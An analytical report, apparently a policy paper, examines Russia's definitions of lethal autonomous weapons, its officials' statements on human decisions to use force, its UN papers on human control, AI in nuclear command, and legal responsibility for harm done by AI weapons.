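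The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for IHL, supports this approach. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the characterisation essential and urged states not to reduce its scope. According to a UN transcript from September 2026, the GGE then adopted its final report by consensus. The July draft contained a characterisation of this kind, so Russia can apparently accept a functional description in a report, though that does not make it Russia's own definition.

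The American directive on autonomy in weapons also defines them by function. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

| Weapon | Russian definition of LAWS | GGE characterisation, backed by the ICRC | US directive |
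|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | Not a LAWS: a sailor supervises it, and it is an existing system | LAWS, unless states exclude the type | Autonomous, under an operator's supervision |
| Missile that picks among ships | Not a LAWS: it is a munition | LAWS | Semi-autonomous if an operator selected that group of ships, otherwise autonomous |
| Drone that locks on to a target an operator chose | Not a LAWS: an operator is involved | Not a LAWS: a person selected the target | Semi-autonomous |
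| Drone that searches an area and attacks what it recognises | Not a LAWS if it is a munition; otherwise unclear | LAWS | Autonomous |

These are readings of the definitions, since none of the three bodies has published such a table.

The ship's gun best supports Russia's complaint about functional definitions, because it selects and engages targets, yet few people consider it a menace to civilians. Glukhov noted that the US Navy's Aegis system, in which an operator normally decides, also has a setting that destroys targets without human intervention. The Americans call such guns autonomous but exempt many of them from senior review. The ICRC would restrict LAWS to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships, and a gun that shoots down missiles would meet that restriction.

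A ship might fire the missile towards an enemy formation beyond the horizon, where its seeker finds five vessels and its computer picks one by size and position. The Soviet P-700 Granit, in service since 1983, reportedly had a computer for such tasks. Russia's definition excludes the missile, however much of the target selection is left to its computer, as long as a missile counts as a munition. The ministry's 2018 list is less clear, because it excludes unguided munitions and those under an operator's control but does not mention munitions that guide themselves. The GGE's wording covers the missile, and for good reason, because if one of the five vessels is a civilian tanker, whether the missile hits it depends on how the computer tells the vessels apart.

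All three approaches classify the drone that locks on in much the same way. Its pilot marks a truck on the screen, and the software follows the truck and steers the drone into it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, describes Russia's current drones in Ukraine as semi-autonomous, with a person making the final decision to engage. The software can lose the truck behind a tree and lock on to another vehicle. The drone would then hit something nobody had selected, but it would still be semi-autonomous under the American directive, which classifies weapons by what they are intended to do.

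Russia's definition of a LAWS is hardest to apply to drones that search for their own targets. For example, an officer marks an area on a map, and the drone flies there, looks for armoured vehicles and attacks one without an operator's approval. Two such drones could use identical recognition software and still be classified differently. If the drone destroys itself in the attack, Russians would call it a *barrazhiruyushchy boepripas*, a loitering munition, and the definition excludes munitions. If it drops a bomb and flies home, it seems to fit the definition exactly, because it is uncrewed, it is not a munition and no operator took part after launch.

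Russia's 2019 paper describes unmanned aerial vehicles in general as a particular case of highly automated systems and therefore not LAWS. Read literally, this excludes every drone, even one that meets all the definition's conditions. Russia's 2024 and 2025 submissions do not repeat the exclusion, and Russia has not said whether it still applies.

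## Who decides to use force: statements by Russian leaders and generals

Two senior Russian military officials have said publicly that artificial intelligence does not decide to use weapons. Most others who have spoken about military AI since 2022 have talked about how fast and effective it makes the armed forces. Their reported remarks set no limit on what a machine may do.

### Three claims about the human role

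People who discuss these statements often run together three claims:

- Human decision: only a person may decide to attack.
- Power to stop: a person must be able to halt an attack that is under way.
- Human responsibility: a person answers for the attack.

The decision to attack, the ability to stop a weapon and responsibility for a strike can each exist without the others. A ship's crew can stop a gun firing in automatic mode, although nobody decides to shoot at each missile. An officer who launches an anti-radar munition with no radio link has decided to attack but cannot call the munition back. A court could hold a commander responsible for a strike by a weapon that he neither aimed nor could have stopped.

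### What officials have said since 2022

The table lists the main remarks in date order, with the claim each speaker made, as far as news reports show.

| Date | Speaker | Setting | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2022 | President Vladimir Putin | Defence Ministry board meeting | None |
| 18 August 2023 | Alexander Osadchuk, head of the ministry's innovation directorate | Interview with Zvezda, the ministry's television channel | Human decision |
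| August 2024 | Vasily Yelistratov, head of the ministry's AI department | Army-2024 arms show | None |
| 23 February 2025 | Denis Manturov, first deputy prime minister | Remarks to Channel One television | None |
| 17 December 2025 | Defence Minister Andrei Belousov | Ministry's year-end board meeting | None |
| 9 February 2026 | Colonel General Vasily Trushin, deputy chief of the General Staff | Interview with the ministry's newspaper, Krasnaya Zvezda | Human decision, in a weaker form |
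| 23 June 2026 | Belousov | Putin's meeting with graduates of military and security academies | None |
| 24 November 2026 | Dmitry Shcherbinin, deputy defence minister | Interview with the daily Kommersant | None stated outright |

Putin wanted the army to use AI more actively "at all levels of decision-making". He added that experience, including that of recent months, showed that the most efficient weapons work quickly and almost automatically, according to TASS's *Artificial intelligence to be used in army decision-making* (2022). This judgement about what works in battle is compatible with a rule that people decide, but Putin did not state such a rule. Because he is commander-in-chief, the officials who choose weapons have more reason to act on his preference for speed than on a department head's televised remarks.

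Osadchuk made the clearest claim that humans will keep the decision to use force. When the interviewer asked what would remain an exclusively human responsibility in the army, he replied, "We will never be able to trust this to artificial intelligence." TASS paraphrased him as saying that AI will never have the right to use weapons. He did think AI could identify things and offer advice on decisions. Identification is a large exception, because an officer who sees only the label "tank" on a screen is relying on the software for the most important fact. Osadchuk did not cite any rule that would stop commanders from letting AI use weapons.

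A year later Yelistratov said that AI had made it possible to use Russian armoured vehicles without crews, and that it helps military personnel make decisions. The Russian news site www1.ru, in *Ministry of Defense*, also reported his view that only intelligent systems can resist the enemy's uncrewed boats. Some of the upgrades he listed keep a person involved, such as gun mounts that a soldier fires by remote control. But his point about the boats suggests less human involvement, because if only a machine can stop an attacking boat, having to wait for a person's approval would start to look like a disadvantage.

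Manturov said in TASS's *AI already being integrated into Russian equipment* (2025) that AI helps "primarily in data-processing and, of course, in the prompt destruction of the target".

Belousov announced in December 2025 that the forces had begun to receive uncrewed systems with automatic target acquisition and autonomous navigation, and that deliveries would grow exponentially in 2026, according to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025). In English, "acquisition" can mean either finding a target or locking on to one the pilot has pointed out. If he used the usual Russian term, *zakhvat tseli*, he probably meant locking on, which leaves the choice of target with the pilot. In June 2026 he told the graduates that the forces were actively introducing elements of AI and robotic systems, and that the graduates' job would include improving the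 tactics for using them, according to Vesti's *Russian Armed Forces Actively Introduce Equipment with AI* (2026).

Trushin, who chairs the General Staff's Military Scientific Committee, said that AI "is primarily an operator's assistant, not a decision maker", according to TASS's *AI to ensure military superiority for army*. In the same interview, he said that people can no longer maintain the necessary speed of control without technological support. His examples included ground-based strike systems that use machine vision for "semi-autonomous" target detection and acquisition.

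The two remarks are consistent if the machine sorts the data and a person then decides. But officers who cannot process the data unaided cannot check the machine's answer against the data themselves. They can only judge whether it looks plausible. Trushin also described what AI is without forbidding other roles for it, and "primarily" leaves room for exceptions.

Shcherbinin, who oversees digital and technological development at the ministry, gave the most detailed account of software that advises on targets. According to Kommersant's *Defence Ministry Describes Combat Trials of AI Systems* (2026), he described systems that merge data from sensors, open sources and satellites into a constantly updated model of the battlefield, in which AI identifies objects and the links between them. Such systems can recommend targets and suggest a weapon for each, based on the weapon's speed, range, accuracy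 and cost. He cited products of the American companies Palantir and Anduril as examples and said that Russia was introducing such systems, some of them already in combat trials. Kommersant does not specify which functions Russia is testing.

A recommendation normally implies that somebody else decides, but Shcherbinin's reported remarks include no rule on who must approve a strike or how. The state news agency RIA Novosti made the story sound more dramatic in *AI for Decision-Making in Battle Undergoes Combat Trials* (2026). The article opens by referring to AI "allowing decisions to be made" on the battlefield. In Russian, this could mean either that AI decides or that it helps people decide, but the quotes from Shcherbinin support only the second meaning.

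Svod is a set of digital services that shows Russian troops the situation in the air and on the ground and lets neighbouring units exchange target data. All six Russian groupings of forces were using it to some extent by September 2026. In the full interview, Kommersant's *AI Has Already Become a Factor of Military Superiority* (2026), Shcherbinin said that Svod does not automate the command of troops. But Svod is only part of the ministry's work on AI, and Zvezda (2026) reported that he also listed the control of weapons and equipment among the uses of AI.

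### Interviews and adopted documents

The claim that a human decides to use force appears in interviews with Osadchuk and Trushin. For conventional weapons, it does not seem to appear in any public document that Russia has adopted. The 2019 Guiding Principles keep humans responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, which is different from requiring humans to make those decisions. Available accounts of the 2022 Concept mention accountability but no ban on decisions by machines. Russia's UN papers include the power to stop an attack among measures of human control, but none of the officials in the table mentioned it in their reported remarks. On the public evidence, a Russian officer who let a drone choose its own target would contradict Osadchuk, but it is not clear that he would break a rule.

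Russian diplomats have not tried to make the claim an international rule either. The Russian news site Lenta.ru, in *The Main Feature of Russia's Military Use of AI* (2026), cited a Washington Post report that Russia and the United States got several provisions on human control over AI decisions removed from a text during the Geneva talks of 31 August to 4 September 2026.

In an interview with Lenta.ru, Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, set out to summarise Moscow's position, though he is not an official spokesman. He said that the individual, the command and the state remain responsible for complying with international humanitarian law when AI is used, and that people and state bodies decide whether to develop, deploy and use such systems. This combines the claim of human responsibility with a very broad version of human decision, in which a person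 only has to order the weapon's use.

### "Any armoured vehicle in this square"

Suppose an officer marks a square with two-kilometre sides on a map and launches a drone set to attack any armoured vehicle it finds there within 20 minutes. The square contains a tank, a troop carrier and an armoured ambulance whose red cross is covered in mud. The drone attacks the troop carrier.

The officer decided that the drone would attack an armoured vehicle, and where and when, but nobody chose this particular troop carrier. The officer may not even have known it was there.

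An artillery commander who orders fire on the same square does not choose which vehicle the shells will hit either. But he knows they may hit anything in it, so he has to consider beforehand whether he may fire on the whole area. Because the drone can distinguish between targets, an officer may be tempted to send it into a square that also contains things he must not attack. He then relies on the software to tell an ambulance from a troop carrier, and whether the strike is lawful may depend on that distinction.

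A reasonable test is whether the officer had good grounds at launch to believe that any target the drone might select would be lawful. If scouts had watched the square all morning and seen only enemy tanks, the drone would select from targets he had already accepted, and it would be fair to say that he decided to attack whichever one it hit. If he knew only that the front line ran nearby, he would have left part of that decision to the drone. The larger the square and the longer the search, the less his order determines what the drone attacks.

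The claim that only a person may decide to attack can be read loosely or strictly. The loose reading requires a person to order the attack, as the officer did. This forbids almost nothing, because somebody launches or switches on nearly every weapon. The strict reading requires a person to choose the target, which nobody did in this case. That would rule out many weapons, including the old Granit anti-ship missile if its computer really does choose among ships. Kozyulin's version is the loose one. Trushin's remark fits the strict reading better, since a drone that finds and attacks a vehicle unaided is hard to describe as an operator's assistant. Osadchuk's remark could be read either way.

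The officer can stop the attack only if the radio link works. With a good link, he could watch the video and call the drone off when it turned towards the ambulance. But armies want drones that work alone largely because jamming cuts the link, so he is likely to lose that ability in the conditions he chose the drone for.

However, the strict reading does not guarantee careful judgement. A staff officer might approve targets one at a time from a list compiled by software, with ten seconds for each and only the software's recommendation to look at. He chooses every target, but he may know less about any of them than the drone officer whose scouts had watched the square all morning.

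### Nuclear weapons

With nuclear weapons, the human role lies almost entirely in the decision to launch. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight, so the power to stop the attack ends at launch, and holding someone responsible after a nuclear war would do little good.

Russia's public nuclear doctrine, which Putin approved in an updated form in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. Of Russia's adopted documents, it comes closest to stating that a human makes the decision to use force. However, the rule only specifies which official has the authority, not what AI may do in the systems that warn the president and carry out his order.

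Russian specialists have discussed those systems more openly than officials have. Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Institute of World Economy and International Relations in Moscow, wrote about them for the Russian International Affairs Council when the ministry's ERA technology park was still new. He said elements of AI were already supporting decisions about the strategic nuclear forces. He expected AI to help assess the scale, source and possible purpose of an incoming attack, and then help plan the retaliation.

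Stefanovich also discussed Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, a Soviet-built backup system for passing on the order to retaliate if an attack has cut off the leadership. He thought the system could theoretically issue and carry out launch orders by itself, but wrote that "a human always remains part of the decision-making chain". This is weak evidence because he is an outside researcher describing a secret system. He added that fully automating a retaliatory strike is technically feasible, and that the idea of giving machines the authority in advance might return if relations between the nuclear powers deteriorated quickly.

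Stefanovich was more worried that people might stay in the chain but form their view of the situation entirely from a machine's conclusions, and that an enemy might tamper with the data the machine relies on. A Soviet case from September 1983 shows why a view independent of the machine matters. The early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. If AI had already merged every source into one assessment, an officer in his position might have had nothing to compare it with.

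*Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter from the Russian think tank PIR Center, describes AI as a way to strengthen nuclear command and communications, which makes retaliation inevitable and so improves deterrence. An enemy who knows that a first strike cannot prevent retaliation has less reason to attempt one. This argument is sound as long as the attack is real. If the warning is false, a system that makes retaliation more certain is more dangerous. The case for using AI to keep communications working is therefore much stronger than the case for using it to judge whether an attack has begun.

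Russia is modernising its strategic nuclear forces. The Kremlin named them first among the priority areas when it announced that the arms programme for 2027–2036 would make wide use of AI and other new technologies, according to TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* (2025). The announcement did not specify what AI would do in these forces.

On 1 December 2025, Russia voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on artificial intelligence in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that human control and oversight be maintained over these systems. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes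 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea and three states without nuclear weapons also voted against it. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, called the resolution the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of artificial intelligence in these systems.

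According to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, Russia objected that it was premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves. Its vote therefore does not show that it wants machines to launch missiles. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the benefits of AI. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

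But the resolution takes note of public commitments by four of these states. China and the United States affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and France and Britain have affirmed a similar policy. The resolution cites no such commitment from Russia. Russia's objection to the forum does not explain this, because a government can make such a declaration outside the General Assembly. Russian doctrine already gives the decision to the president, so a promise not to hand it to a machine would seem to require little change from Moscow, unless it wants to keep the option of automated retaliation that Stefanovich described.

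## What Russia means by human control

In papers to the UN, Russian diplomats write about human control rather than repeating Alexander Osadchuk's "never". They use the phrase to cover far more than a person's decision to attack. It includes a soldier switching off a drone and a factory inspector rejecting a faulty one.

What Russia means by human control is partly a matter of language, because Russian has two words for "control". *Kontrol* means checking or oversight, as in passport control or quality control. *Upravlenie* means steering, operating or commanding. The Russian original of Russia's 2025 paper, *Документ Российской Федерации во исполнение резолюции ГА ООН 79/239*, uses *kontrol* for human control and *upravlenie* for the "direct control" that Russia does not insist on. Russia therefore holds that people must oversee a weapon but need not steer it.

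The vocabulary does not explain away the dispute in Geneva, though. The "meaningful human control" that Russia rejects is also *kontrol* in Russian.

### The rule and its changes since 2021

Russia says a weapon's control system should provide for "intervention by a human operator or the upper-level control system". The intervention may change how the weapon is operating or switch it off, partly or completely. The Russian original refers to the "possibility" of intervention, so the rule requires designers to build in a way to interrupt the weapon without requiring anyone to use it. Under Russia's approach, each state chooses its own forms and methods of human control, which can include "means other than direct control". Russia applied the rule to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2024 and to all weapons with AI in 2025.

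| | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | LAWS | LAWS | Weapons and equipment with AI | Military uses of AI |
| Operator or upper-level system can intervene | Absent | Present | Present | Absent |
| Eight means of control | Absent | Present | Present | Present, as "possible methods" |
| Control rests on the information available when a person decides | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent |
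| Continuous monitoring by an operator | Absent | Among measures to reduce risk | Among measures to reduce risk | Absent |
| Concepts that Russia rejects | "Meaningful human control"; "form and degree of human involvement" | The same two | The same two, "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" | "Reliability, explainability and traceability" |

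The largest change came between 2021 and 2024. In 2021 the Russian Federation only committed itself to keeping human control over LAWS, however "advanced" they became. By 2024 it was more precise, describing a technical feature that an engineer could build and an inspector could test. But under the new wording, something other than a human operator could also intervene, which Russia had not mentioned in 2021.

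In 2025 Russia extended the rule to weapons outside its definition of LAWS, especially loitering munitions, as long as their software counts as AI.

Russia added in 2025 that people always bear responsibility for their decisions to use force, and that control is based on all the information available at the moment of decision. The second point resembles how lawyers judge commanders under international humanitarian law, by what they could have known at the time. It also ties control to the decision to use the weapon, which may come long before the weapon strikes.

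Russia wrote much less about control in its 2026 paper, but its position has probably not changed. It wrote the paper for a three-day exchange of views in Geneva, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI Military Domain*, describes as the first UN meeting of its kind on military AI. Most of the paper responds to a report by the Secretary-General, and Russia referred readers to its 2025 contribution for its principles.

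### The eight means

The letters below are those of the 2024 and 2025 papers.

- (a) **Reliability and fault tolerance.** Engineers build these in before launch, and they work during the attack without a person. A drone with a spare navigation system stays on course when the main one fails. It will attack a wrong target just as dependably if its program accepts that target.
- (b) **Limits on types of targets.** Designers or planners set these before launch, and the software applies them during the attack, with no person needed. An instruction to attack only tanks protects a bus if the software can tell a bus from a tank.
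- (c) **Limits on duration, area and scale.** People set these before launch too, and the weapon applies them alone. They are usually more dependable than limits on targets, because measuring time and position is simpler than recognising a vehicle. Russia does not explain "scale", which could mean the number of weapons or the number of attacks.
- (d) **Timely intervention and deactivation.** This happens during the attack. It needs a person at that moment if the operator intervenes, but the rule lets the upper-level control system do so instead.
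- (e) **Testing in realistic conditions.** People do this before launch and play no part in it during an attack. The results apply only to conditions like those of the test, so a summer trial is a poor guide to how a drone will recognise vehicles in snow.
- (f) **Admitting only trained people to operate the weapon.** Commanders check qualifications before the mission. This ensures that anyone who operates the weapon is competent, but it does not require anyone to operate it during the attack.
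- (g) **Control of production.** Inspectors check the parts and the finished weapon in the factory, before launch. Nobody has to do anything during the attack.
- (h) **Control of sorting and disposal.** The English versions refer to "presorting" or "disassembly", but the Russian word, *razbrakovka*, means sorting out defective items. Inspectors do this before a weapon reaches the troops, and disposal comes at the end of its service. Neither needs a person during an attack.

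Russia counts even factory inspection as a way to control a weapon, and Britain also takes a broad view of control. Britain told the GGE on 1 September 2026 that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls needed to comply with international humanitarian law, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). But Britain added that people must keep the judgement that the law requires, whereas Russia's list doesn't mention judgement.

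### The minimum human role

Russia wrote that control "can be exercised" by these eight means, but it did not write that a weapon needs all of them or that any of them must meet a certain standard. Its only firm requirement is that the control system allow somebody or something to intervene.

Read literally, Russia's description of human control leaves people with a small role once the weapon has been built. In its passages on responsibility, Russia requires that an official who knows how the weapon works give it a task and order its use. After that, nobody has to approve the target or watch the attack.

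The eight means could still add up to strict control. Suppose a navy has a thoroughly tested munition that attacks only warships' radars, and sends it for ten minutes over a stretch of sea with no civilian traffic. The crew has limited the target, time and area, and few people would object to the result. But an army could use the same three kinds of limit to send a munition after "vehicles" over a town for six hours. Russia's list does not distinguish between these cases, because it sets no minimum strictness for any limit. Russia would answer that IHL forbids the attack on the town anyway. That may well be true, but the town's protection would then come from IHL rather than the list.

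### The "upper-level control system"

The upper-level control system could be a headquarters staffed by people. If a drone's operator lost contact, officers at a brigade command post might order it home through another channel. Mako, in a commentary for the Lieber Institute, seems to assume something like this, since he links Russia's "upper-level oversight" to a human commander who makes the final decision. Russia introduces the rule as a way to ensure human control, which supports his reading.

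The "upper level" could also be a computer. Engineers use the term for the part of an automated system that supervises simpler controllers, with or without a dispatcher at a screen. If a program coordinating twenty drones switches one off because two have chosen the same tank, it has intervened and deactivated a weapon, as the rule provides, without any person taking part.

The wording allows both readings. The "or" shows that Russia counts the upper-level system separately from the weapon's operator, but not whether people have to run that system. Russia could settle the question by adding that a human must be in charge of it, but none of these papers includes that requirement.

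Pakistan raised a similar problem on 1 September about the GGE chair's draft, in which "human judgment and control" had become "control and human judgment". It objected that "control" on its own could be read to mean that "a machine could control itself". The draft did, however, specify that human beings exercise the control, directly or indirectly.

### Continuous monitoring

In 2024 and 2025 Russia also listed nine ways to reduce the risks of these weapons. One was for an operator to monitor the weapon continuously and be able to order an emergency end to its mission. This is much stricter than any of the eight means of control, because a human must watch the weapon throughout the mission and an upper-level system cannot take the operator's place.

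The English translation makes the conflict look smaller than it is, because the Russian word for this "monitoring" is also *kontrol*. Russia therefore recommends continuous control by an operator on one page and leaves the form of control to each state on another.

The two passages are compatible only because Russia wrote that states "may" take the measures on its risk list, including monitoring. An army could leave out the monitoring and still follow the rule on control. A Russian diplomat could cite the monitoring to reassure critics, then defend an unmonitored weapon by pointing to each state's freedom. There is no evidence that Russia planned this, and different officials may have drafted the two lists.

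### A munition that loses its radio link

Suppose an officer sends a loitering munition to search a ten-kilometre strip of farmland for armoured vehicles. It can fly for 40 minutes, and its operator can call it off by radio. After 12 minutes, jamming cuts the link, and the munition goes on searching. After 20 minutes, a patrol reports that several enemy crews in the strip have surrendered and are standing beside their vehicles. International humanitarian law forbids attacking people who have surrendered, but the operator can no longer call the munition off.

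Most of the eight means are no help at this point. The factory checks, the sorting, the tests and the operator's training all came before the flight. Reliability makes matters worse, because a reliable munition will keep searching for vehicles as instructed. The limit on targets does not protect the crews, because they are standing next to the kind of target the munition is searching for.

The limits on time and area help somewhat. They keep the munition inside the strip and end the search after 40 minutes, and a 15-minute limit would have ended it before the crews surrendered. Deactivation would solve the problem completely, but the signal cannot get through. A higher headquarters would face the same difficulty unless it had a link unaffected by the jamming.

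The munition still seems to comply with the Russian rule. Its control system provides for intervention, and Russia does not require the link to survive jamming or specify what a weapon must do when the link fails. If a program on board can count as the upper-level control system, the munition complies even while out of contact, since the program can end the flight when the time runs out. The munition is no longer continuously monitored, but Russia only recommends continuous monitoring.

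The designers could have programmed the munition to stop searching and crash in an empty field if it lost the link. The operator could then have stopped it at any time while it could still attack. The military objection is that an enemy could defeat every such munition by jamming it. A fibre-optic cable avoids this problem because radio jamming does not affect it, but the cable's length limits the weapon's range.

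Turkey, like Russia, wants weapons to keep working under jamming. On 31 August 2026, it told the GGE that systems must keep some autonomy to complete their missions or defend themselves when communications fail, according to the United Nations transcript. Brazil, by contrast, argued that a munition which can search for hours or days raises almost the same problems as an autonomous weapon, even if an operator chose its specific target, because circumstances may change. Brazil wanted to exclude such a weapon from the GGE's characterisation of LAWS only if people had also determined the time and circumstances of the attack.

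Brazil's point is good and applies even more strongly to the munition over the farmland, whose operator did not choose a specific target. The value of the officer's decision at launch depends on how quickly things change in the strip. Forty minutes may be reasonable over an empty training ground but far too long where units are surrendering.

### Russia's case against "meaningful human control"

Russia explains only briefly why it rejects the phrase "meaningful human control". In 2021 it wrote that the phrase is generally not relevant to the law and risks politicising the discussion. It repeated this in 2024, and in 2025 it made the same objection to "context-appropriate human control and judgement". A clause in the GGE's December 2025 draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), begins with almost the same words. According to SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, the concept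 was one of two themes that received particular attention in the talks.

Other states have argued the point in more detail than Russia. Israel told the GGE that treating "human judgment and control" as a single concept strongly suggests ongoing human control over the weapon. It also argued that judgment and control are possible ways to comply with IHL, not rules of IHL themselves.

Singapore objected to a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon system's operation. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully. This would be a strong objection to a rule requiring a person to approve every shot.

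Most supporters of human control do not propose such a rule. Norway replied the same day that the wording would not require constant direct control. It said that if the law requires a judgement at a certain point, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that point. For the ship's gun, they could make the judgement before switching on the automatic mode, by checking that no airliner is likely to cross the area. For the munition over the farmland, the law requires a new judgement when the crews surrender, but the officer cannot apply it.

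### The ICRC's answer

The ICRC agrees with Russia that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon. According to its statement in the United Nations transcript, IHL requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The ICRC believes this requirement follows from existing rules, under which users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do.

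A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) similarly concluded from the duty to take precautions that an autonomous weapon's course of action must be predictable and that users must be able to adjust or cancel its effects if necessary. Norway argued that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires constant care to spare civilians, calls for reassessment as circumstances change. It feared that the chair's draft treated a decision made before activation as sufficient in every case.

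These arguments counter Russia's claim that human control standards have no relation to law. A commander who cannot foresee or limit what a weapon will hit cannot take the precautions that IHL treaties require. This is true even though, as Russia rightly says, no IHL treaty contains the words "meaningful human control".

A better objection is that "meaningful" is vague, though Russia is not well placed to make it. An officer cannot tell from the word whether a search may last ten minutes or ten hours, and the ICRC accepts that the measures it supports set no such thresholds. Russia already accepts the IHL rule against "excessive" harm to civilians, which gives no number either, and its own list requires intervention to be "timely", a term no more exact than "meaningful".

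The chair's draft included several practical measures that are also on Russia's list: limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. The main disagreement is about whether states have to use them. The ICRC said all the measures are required, though their details will vary. Pakistan likewise denied that they are "a menu from which states may select according to convenience". Canada and Israel, like Russia, did not consider them obligatory in every case.

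The ICRC's proposal to allow only targets that are military by nature is also stricter than Russia's list, which mentions limits on types of targets but does not specify which types. A farmhouse is not military by nature, but it can become a lawful target while soldiers are firing from it. A weapon that arrives an hour later may hit the house after it has become civilian again.

It is less clear whether the GGE treated human control as part of existing law. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair moved the concept from the part of the draft on existing IHL obligations to the part on obligations specific to LAWS. The new placement fits Russia's view somewhat better than the ICRC's, although the chair may only have wanted a tidier text.

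Some states accepted indirect control but worried that it could become a formality. Nigeria did not want the phrase to permit "nominal or ineffective human involvement". Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, told the GGE in March that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control.

### Reliability and explainability

Russia's objection to the technical terms is harder to follow. It rejected "reliability" as a concept for the talks in 2025 and 2026, yet its own list of means of control begins with increased reliability. In 2026 it also cited reliability as an advantage of military AI. Predictability is a similar case. Russia wrote in 2021 that limits on targets, time and area could make LAWS more predictable and so promote compliance with IHL.

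Russia may accept these qualities as aims for its own engineers but reject them as international standards that other governments could use to judge its weapons. That position would be consistent and would fit Russia's insistence that each state choose its own forms of control. But the reason Russia gave in 2026 was that "reliability, explainability and traceability" are subjective and non-legal. The claim of subjectivity is weak for reliability, because testers can count how often a drone fails or misidentifies a vehicle.

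The argument is more persuasive for explainability. Engineers usually cannot fully explain why a neural network classified a particular image as a tank. A rule requiring a full explanation could keep most image recognition out of weapons, including software that makes fewer mistakes than a soldier.

According to a UN transcript, one delegation made a more modest demand in the GGE, arguing that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. An officer does not need to understand the network's calculations for that. If he knows that the software often mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles at dusk, he can decide not to launch the munition then.

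INHR, an organisation that holds expert dialogues on military AI, said on 31 August that control depends on whether a person can understand and direct a system, as well as intervene. For example, an operator who cannot tell that a munition has started to follow the wrong vehicle would not know to press the stop button.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported that negotiators dropped the technical terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the GGE's final report, and named Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. The GGE report does affirm that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and Russia did not block it.

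Russia could accept that sentence without abandoning its own rule. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said shortly before the report's adoption that it understood "control and human judgment" to set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and not to require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use. Under that reading, Russia's rule is compatible with the report even for a weapon that nobody can reach by radio.

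## Who is responsible when an AI weapon does harm

Russia's rule on human control allows a weapon to keep attacking after its operator has lost contact with it. If it then hits the wrong target, Russia's position is that the official who sent it is responsible. That official has to explain what happened, but the position doesn't establish whom a court could punish, and the military lawyer E. A. Glukhov argued that there might be nobody.

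### The official rule

In its 2025 submission, the Russian Federation said that states and individuals, "including developers and manufacturers", are responsible under international law for their decisions to develop and use weapons with AI. It said the official who assigns such a weapon's mission and orders its use is responsible for that use.

The Russian Federation proposed this rule in nearly the same words for LAWS in 2021, and in 2025 it mainly extended the rule to all weapons with AI.

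The official should have "adequate knowledge and skills" about how the weapon works. He should also decide whether to use it and plan how. For a drone that searches for armoured vehicles, adequate knowledge would presumably include which vehicles the software confuses, and in what weather. Russia does not define "adequate" or specify who checks whether an official meets the standard. A battalion commander who had never seen the test results would not meet the requirement but would still be responsible.

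The rule seems to assume that one person does all this. In practice a staff planner may choose the area, a commander may sign the order and an operator may enter the mission. In 2024 the Russian Federation separately mentioned "a person planning to conduct a military operation", who decides whether and how to use the weapon. Even if the planner made the decisive mistake, the rule places responsibility for the weapon's use on whoever assigned the mission and ordered that use.

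In its 2026 paper, the Russian Federation added the premise behind the rule, that the law's limits on warfare "apply to humans rather than to machines". Hardly anyone disputes this, but if only people can break the law, a machine's mistake is not in itself a breach. A prosecutor has to find a person who did something wrong, and there may not always be one.

As worded, Russia's rule makes people responsible for their decisions to develop and use weapons, not for everything the weapons do afterwards. An official who made a sensible decision to use a drone could accept full responsibility for that decision and still face no penalty if the drone killed the wrong people.

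### Glukhov's argument

In the 2022 article that CNA translated, Glukhov's argument runs as follows:

1. Russian law has general rules on the use of weapons and on liability for harm, but they take no account of AI.
2. Nobody can break a rule that does not exist.
3. Without a broken rule there is no offence, and so no legal liability. Under Article 54 of the Constitution, nobody can be liable for an act that was not an offence when he committed it.

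Glukhov added that the law had not settled which military personnel could be criminally liable for harm done by robots. He also pointed out that neither international nor Russian law requires a person to take part in a robot's lethal action, whether by "pulling the trigger" or by approving a decision.

He did not think technical specifications could replace legislation, because they only describe a product's desirable features, whereas a law binds everyone and the state can enforce it.

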